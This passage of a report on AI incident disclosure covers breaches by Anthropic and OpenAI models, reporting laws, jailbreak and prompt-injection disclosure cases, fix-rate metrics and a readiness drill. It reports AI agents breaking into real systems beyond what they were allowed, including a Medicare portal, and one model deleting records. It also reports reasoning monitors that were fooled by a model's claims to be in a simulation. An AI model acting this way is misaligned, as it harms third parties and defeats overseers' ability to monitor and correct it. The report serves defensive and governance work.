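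Finding all four again is encouraging, but it's a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and its designers already knew what the four looked like. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much. If 3,000 of them contained no incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, or about 472,000 incidents among those the first stage passed over. A better check is to plant invented incidents of several kinds in the records and count how many the search finds.

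A model used to read the transcripts can be misled by their contents. Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation as true. The first stage of the large search was less exposed to this problem because it looked for traces of what the model did, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

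The first explanation was also partly wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. Staff later replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In its later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company's early claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early notice is still worth sending, but it should focus on what was accessed and when, and leave the cause open.

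### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took much longer to tell the victim of one of its own agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

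OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Discovering the breach took at most 54 days, and notifying the agency took another 29.

Anthropic wasn't quicker at noticing. Its earliest incidents dated from April and January, and it found them in July and August. But it told the organisations in the first three incidents within three days of identifying what had happened, and a company can control that part of the delay most easily. OpenAI may have needed some of the 29 days to establish what the agent had taken, but it could have sent a short warning first.

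OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had been able to make the server carry out instructions. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or login details. Staff at Services Australia opened the email during a daily inbox check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

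OpenAI had sent its message through a channel meant for bug reports from outsiders, so it waited with the other reports. The agency's security operations centre worked around the clock, but nobody there was watching that inbox. Phoning the centre would probably have saved a day and a half. When the breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

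### What the law requires

Some companies now have legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing *systemic risk*, and for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of general-purpose models can also choose to sign a code of practice that adds detail to the rules. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

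| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers, to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident has affected its security | Early warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident | In force since 11 September 2026 |
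| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that have signed, to the same bodies | A serious incident | First report within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
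| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national market authorities | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

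Most of these deadlines start only once something bad has happened. Suppose the company with the email assistant sells it as an app in the EU. The researcher's report doesn't oblige it to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act, because she used a test account and no attacker has exploited the flaw. If a criminal then steals a customer's invoices the same way, the company must send the warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the theft. It must also inform affected users. The 24-hour deadline is hard to meet if nobody reads the reporting inbox at weekends.

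The pharmacy with a chatbot on its website is probably not a manufacturer under the Act, because it provides a service rather than selling a software product. If the chatbot leaks prescriptions, data protection law is more likely to set the pharmacy's deadlines. Once the postponed AI Act rules apply, businesses that use high-risk systems will also have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

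California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not have covered earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Medicare breach, which apparently injured nobody, would also be hard to fit into California's definition.

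OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It published six reports with the policy in September. Johnston would rather expand the law, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy.

These laws leave two large gaps. First, they don't cover a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. On the known facts, Fable 5's jailbreak wouldn't have triggered any report in the table, and the government ended up using export controls, which nobody had designed for this. Second, the AI Act and SB 53 require reports to regulators, not victims, so a developer could meet every deadline without telling an organisation whose systems its model had broken into. Under the EU code, a report due five days after 12 August would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August, rather than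 to Services Australia.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. On 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 directive, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which calls for a clearinghouse to help identify and fix software vulnerabilities. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the Treasury and CISA among the agencies with tasks under the order. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order favours voluntary measures and disclaims any power to require licences for AI models.

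The clearinghouse is therefore quite different from the one that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks. It could help spread a warning about a bug that an AI model found in widely used software, but a method for bypassing Fable 5's classifiers does not clearly fall within its scope. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse. It has separately promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for testing, but it did not specify a deadline in hours.

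Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

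The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five commitments sets a time limit for responding to a jailbreak or telling a victim. The new teams could still help if each company lets its team restrict a model as well as monitor it. An auditor could test this by submitting a realistic report on a Saturday night and timing the response. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Microsoft have not signed the commitments.

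### Decisions to settle in advance

The first decision is who may restrict a model, and on what evidence. Disabling one function for an evening costs little, so the person on duty should be able to do it on a plausible report. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use costs a great deal, and needs stronger evidence or more serious harm. A company could start with rules like these:

| What staff know | What to restrict | Who may order it alone |
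|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using a prompt injection to take data or trigger actions | The function they are exploiting | Security lead on duty |
| A jailbreak that gives dangerous help is public, or works across many harmful tasks | All requests on that subject, by refusing them or sending them to a weaker model | Safeguards lead on duty |
| A trusted reporter has a serious jailbreak that nobody else seems to know | Borderline requests, by lowering the classifier's threshold, with a review within a day | Safeguards lead on duty |
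| Severe harm is under way and no narrower restriction will stop it | The whole model | Executive on call |

The restriction should stay in place until a named executive reviews it, and the review should have a deadline so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent by neglect. Staff also need to build and test each switch before an emergency, because a restriction is no use if the company can't technically apply it, as Anthropic's experience with nationality checks shows.

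Deployers have to plan for losing a model as well as restricting one. A business that had built its email assistant on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening without warning. It could have moved to another model, but it would have learned little about the replacement from its earlier prompt injection tests. It is safer to choose a fallback model in advance, run the same attacks against it, and decide which functions to turn off if it performs worse.

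The company also has to decide who will notify outside organisations and regulators. If another organisation's systems or data are involved, one person should be responsible for telephoning its security staff, telling them at the start of the call that there has been a break-in, and following up in writing. That person shouldn't have to wait for the public announcement to be ready before calling. Legal staff on call can work out which regulators to notify and when each notification period began.

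For dangerous jailbreaks, a model provider needs a government contact who can receive technical evidence, and an agreement on how each side will share it. Other developers may need a warning if the technique works on their models. A company that reports a rival's jailbreak to the government should send the rival the full details at the same time, since only the rival can retrain its classifier.

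## How often are reported AI flaws fixed, and how can readiness be measured?

Most reports never become emergencies, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the reported flaws are fixed. The public evidence consists of a few researchers' disclosure records, accounts of joint testing by companies and governments, and figures from a firm that sells security tests. Results vary widely, even within one company. OpenAI has fixed some flaws in a day and taken months over others.

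### An early comparison

In 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge told four suppliers of large language-processing systems that unusual characters could mislead their products. For example, someone might get an insult past a hate-speech filter by hiding an invisible character in it, or by swapping a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet, without a human reader noticing the change. The researchers also told nineteen suppliers of software development tools about Trojan Source, a related trick that makes program code look harmless to a human reviewer.

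Most of the toolmakers acted, some after prodding. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted when the researchers gave a talk on the results in 2022, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, found "virtually no changes" more than two years after the reports, again except at Google. Even Google Translate was still vulnerable to characters that reverse the direction of text.

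Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists, unlike operating-system programmers, don't expect to ship urgent patches, and the press took less interest in the language flaws. Security and machine-learning teams may also each expect the other to fix the flaw.

Some of the difference, though, may come from how the flaws were reported. The toolmakers had a fixed 99-day disclosure period, which CERT/CC helped coordinate. For the language systems, the researchers wrote to contacts at the companies because they assumed bug bounties wouldn't cover such flaws.

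### Flaws that government testers found

The fastest well-documented repair came in July 2025, when OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, its product that uses websites and other tools on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the flaws were fixed within one business day. Testers at the US government's CAISI had found the vulnerabilities and first thought that other protections made them useless to attackers. The testers then combined them with a prompt injection, creating an attack that worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

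This was possible probably because the reporters could contact OpenAI directly and had a working demonstration, and because the attack depended partly on conventional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can patch. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a new classifier after the Fable 5 jailbreak report.

From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, meeting roughly weekly and producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led to product changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or to further classifier training. OpenAI says it triaged the reports but doesn't say how many of the flaws it fully fixed or how long each fix took. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off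 so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

Anthropic gave both government bodies similar access to the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* lists universal jailbreaks and attacks disguised with ciphers among the two bodies' findings. Anthropic adjusted individual filters and also changed the system's design.

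AISI's testers had close to the best conditions a reporter could have. They could use unreleased safeguards, read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and keep attacking without losing their accounts. An outside researcher with a web form has none of these advantages, so the one-day repair is a poor guide to how long a flaw she reports will take to fix.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published 29 posts about AI agents, mostly programming assistants that hidden instructions could hijack. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the announcement on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the outcomes in general terms. Many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored reports for months, and a few stopped replying.

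Rehberger gave no totals, but the post titles and his notes on individual vendors allow a partial count:

| Recorded outcome | Posts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The title says the vendor fixed the flaw | 3 | Amp Code |
| The flaw has a CVE identifier | 3 | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
| The vendor acknowledged his reports, then stopped answering | 7 | Devin (3), Windsurf (4) |

These are minimum figures, since the other 16 titles don't give an outcome. Rehberger's overview doesn't separate refusal from silence, so the table has no row for vendors that declined to act. Willison (2025) read the first 15 posts and, in *The Summer of Johann*, reported an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days. Fixing most of them would apparently have made the tools much less useful, so some vendors that stayed silent may have decided not to act.

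In April 2025, Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's report within days, but then left his questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI*. The company behind Windsurf, another programming assistant, also acknowledged his report and then left his questions about a fix unanswered for three months. It then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date, according to an update to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*.

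Other researchers also had trouble with Windsurf. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) lists a first report on 1 August and publication on 17 October, with no reply in between. Tenable (2025) did discuss its report with Windsurf, and on 5 September it suggested making the assistant ask permission before opening a web address, but it was still requesting an update on 9 October. One of Rehberger's attacks had used the same web-reading tool, so at least two separate sources had told Windsurf about the weakness.

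### Reports sent to many vendors at once

Two other studies are more useful for estimating a rate because they state how many vendors the researchers contacted.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer what a user is discussing with a chatbot from the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers told 28 model providers about the flaw in June 2025. By November they could name four (14%) that had put defences in place: OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft. Others declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups. xAI fixed this flaw by August, but under the name SpaceXAI it sent only an automatic reply to the report of the chemical-weapons jailbreak. How a company handles one kind of flaw may not predict much about how it handles another.

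*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested prompt injection against email agents like the one in the invoice example. The researchers contacted 67 vendors. All four makers of the underlying frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports had led to 16 CVE identifiers by publication, but the corresponding vulnerabilities were still open. An acknowledgement or a CVE identifier is therefore weak evidence that a flaw has been fixed.

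### What penetration tests show

The best available comparison between AI flaws and other flaws comes from Cobalt's penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. Cobalt gives the results to the Cyentia Institute for analysis.

| Edition | Serious AI findings resolved | Figures for all types of test |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21% | 69% of serious findings |
| 2026 | 38% | 86% of high-risk findings at the typical organisation; 52% of findings of every severity |

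The 2025 row compares serious AI findings with serious findings in general. In Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), companies had fixed the AI findings less than a third as often. In the 2026 row, neither the 86% nor the 52% is a fair comparison for the 38%. The 86%, from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), describes a typical organisation, so a large customer that fixes very little barely affects it. The 52% includes minor findings, which companies often leave alone. Even so, AI had the lowest resolution rate for high-risk findings of any type of test.

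The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging but uncertain, partly because the 2025 edition covered ten years of tests and the 2026 edition covered five. AI findings are also probably newer than most, so companies have had less time to fix them. Part of the rise may just reflect the extra time they have had to fix last year's findings.

All of the data comes from Cobalt's customers. The 2026 edition covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations, but those organisations chose to pay for testing and may be more careful than average. Hired testers found the flaws, and a company may treat their findings differently from flaws emailed by a stranger. Cobalt also has an interest in making AI look neglected, because it sells dedicated AI testing. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) recommends such testing and states that two serious AI vulnerabilities stay open for each one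 fixed, although a 38% resolution rate works out to about 1.6.

Even so, the gap in 2025 was too large to dismiss. Cobalt's chief technology officer blames it largely on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). That is plausible, since most of these customers presumably buy their models from someone else, but they can still limit what a model may read and do.

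### Why published cases can't give an industry-wide rate

Calculating a fix rate requires knowing how many valid reports companies received, and almost none of them publish that number. The confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise also keep many jailbreaks out of public view, whether or not the developer fixed them.

The cases that become public are an unusual sample of reported flaws. A researcher may publish to put pressure on a slow vendor, or because a fast one has already fixed the flaw and publication is safe. Rehberger wrote about Devin partly because Cognition had stopped answering. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* appeared after OpenAI had fixed the flaw, which PromptArmor had reported on 21 April 2026. Nobody knows how many cases fall between these two kinds, or which kind researchers publish more often. Popular products also attract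 several researchers at once, so one unresponsive vendor can account for many of the published failures.

Fixes are hard to count. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Tenable had found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had addressed some of them. That could count as seven cases or as one, and the single case could count as fixed or unfixed. The time taken to fix a flaw is also hard to measure. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) dates the report to 2 June and the advisory to 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at most 100 days, but it may have released the update much earlier.

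### What a company should measure

A company can see all of its own reports, so it can calculate what outsiders can't. Eight measures cover most of what it needs:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From arrival until a person replies; automatic replies don't count |
| Time to validate | From arrival until an analyst records whether the flaw is real and how severe it is |
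| Time to mitigate | From arrival until a measure that reduces the risk is live in every affected product |
| Time to verify | From arrival until the fix passes tests that the company set beforehand |
| Age of open reports | Days since arrival for each unresolved report, listed by severity |
| Share without an owner | Validated open reports with no named fix owner, divided by all validated open reports |
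| Share reopened | Closed reports that staff had to open again, divided by all closed reports |
| False positives added | Harmless requests blocked after the fix minus those blocked before it, on the same sample |

All four times start when the report arrives. If each stage had its own starting point, a report could wait a month between two teams without the delay counting in either team's time.

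No measure is safe to use alone. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report within days and would have scored well on the first row. Its *Security* page, updated in May 2026, promises an acknowledgement within 48 hours but sets no deadline for a fix, and it asks researchers not to publish until Cognition has resolved the flaw. Cognition could therefore meet its only numerical target while a researcher who agreed to those terms waited indefinitely to publish.

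The share of reports reopened should include those that staff closed for the wrong reason. In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that a prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the ticket because it considered the problem a model safety issue rather than a security issue. Counting only closed tickets would have made this look like a success, although the flaw remained. In June he showed that the planted memories could leak a user's later conversations to an attacker, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, according to the timeline in Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024).

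Managers and engineers should also see the same figures. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The practitioners were probably closer to the truth. The median organisation took 39 days to resolve a high-risk finding, while many aimed for seven, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*.

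### How an average hides old reports

Suppose a company receives 20 valid reports on the same day. It closes 16 of them after six days, and the other four stay open. Six months later, the average time to close a report is still six days because the average includes only closed reports, but four flaws have been open for 180 days.

On day 200 the team fixes one of the four remaining flaws. This makes the product safer, but it raises the average time to fix, the team's main performance measure, from 6 days to about 17 ((16 × 6 + 200) ÷ 17). A manager with a target for that average therefore has an incentive to leave old reports unfixed.

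The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* page uses *half-life*, the number of days a company takes to fix half of its findings, counting those still open. This removes the reward for ignoring old reports, but it can hide them too:

| | Average over closed reports | Half-life of all reports | Oldest open report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 180: 16 closed, 4 open | 6 days | 6 days | 180 days |
| Day 200: 17 closed, 3 open | 17 days | 6 days | 200 days |

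The half-life stays at six days because the company fixed more than half of the reports in the first week. Calculating it separately for severe reports is much more informative. If only five of the 20 reports were severe, including the four old ones, the company had fixed one severe report in five by day 180. Fewer than half would be fixed even after the repair on day 200, so the half-life for severe reports would be more than 200 days. Listing the age of every open severe report is simpler, and works even when there are too few reports for useful statistics.

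### When is a company ready to offer a bounty?

A company that can't keep up with its existing reports will do worse if it pays people to send more. In September 2025, the UK's NCSC and AISI published advice on programmes that invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses, with or without payment. Their first condition, as Rowe summarises it in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, is that developers must already have robust and mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures. Otherwise, they may mishandle the bypasses people report.

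The two agencies also advise developers to look for weaknesses and address them before launch, so they don't pay outsiders to find obvious ones. The scope should state what counts as success. Each report should have a unique identifier, and staff should be able to copy and rerun the attack easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their warning that triage can be costly and that a programme alone doesn't make a model safer. The agencies left some hard questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where somebody will use the model.

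Conventional guidance also puts preparation first. ISO/IEC 30111 places it before receiving reports. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders to the growing risk from vulnerabilities, says that organisations using AI to search their own code will benefit only if they can manage the findings. That includes filtering out false alarms, prioritising the rest, and removing root causes and whole classes of vulnerability. The last of these is the hardest to apply to AI models. A mature product security incident response team (PSIRT) can often eliminate a class of bug such as SQL injection from its code, but an AI developer may have to show maturity by measuring how much risk remains and retesting after each model change.

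The security company Sophos expanded its bug bounty program gradually. It ran private bounties in 2015 and 2016, then opened a public one in December 2017, on the same day it published its disclosure policy. It has since paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or about 19%, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. A private round with 20 invited researchers lets a company test whether its staff can handle the many submissions that don't earn a payment.

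None of this justifies waiting to open a reporting channel until everything else is ready. The flaws exist whether or not anyone can report them, and monitoring an email address takes few resources. The case for waiting applies mainly to bounties, because they create extra reports.

### A two-hour exercise

A company can test its readiness by planting a report, which should go through the real public channel because failures often happen there. The security firm Mindgard sent a flaw to the address in Cursor's security.txt file and spent seven months seeking a proper response. Cursor's security chief eventually explained that an automation failure had kept the report from entering the HackerOne process (Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*). A discussion exercise would probably have missed this failure, because participants would have assumed that this step worked.

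For a model developer, the organiser picks a harmless subject, such as the secret of an invented card trick, and sets up a test copy of the product with a classifier that blocks that subject. Nobody has to handle dangerous text, and customers never see the test copy. She then prepares a jailbreak that reveals the secret about three times in ten. A colleague whom the triage team doesn't know submits it late on a Friday, with one transcript and the name of the test version. She chooses that success rate because an analyst who tries the jailbreak three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time, but with 20 attempts the chance is below 0.1%.

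The garden furniture shop with the email assistant shows how a small deployer could run the exercise. The owner asks a friend to run it during opening hours. The friend adds two invented customers to the order system, then writes to the shop's usual email address as one of them, complaining that the assistant sent her the other customer's address. She attaches a made-up copy of the assistant's reply. Staff know a drill will happen that month, but not when.

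| By | The developer passes if | The shop passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | A person has replied to the reporter and saved the transcript, version and settings | Whoever read the email has recognised a possible data leak and told the person in charge |
| 60 minutes | An analyst has run the attack at least 20 times and recorded the success rate and a severity rating | That person has switched off order lookups without the supplier's help |
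| 90 minutes | A named fix owner has accepted the report, and the safeguards lead has ordered a restriction on the test copy | Staff have saved the original messages and checked the past week's replies for other customers' details |
| 120 minutes | An engineer has applied the restriction, rerun the attack and counted how many of 200 harmless requests it newly blocks | Staff have drafted a report to the supplier's security contact and named the person who would call the affected customer |

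Both teams must also leave the ticket open at the end, since neither has a tested fix. The organiser shouldn't help if the report gets stuck. If she has to tell someone to check the inbox, the company has failed the first row, however well the rest goes.

A two-hour exercise is long enough to test whether a report reaches someone with the authority to act, but too short to retrain a classifier or to test a repair against the hundreds of attacks needed to verify it. A developer should therefore follow one planted report to closure at least once a year. The shop can repeat its exercise whenever it changes supplier or loses the only person who knows the connector's password.
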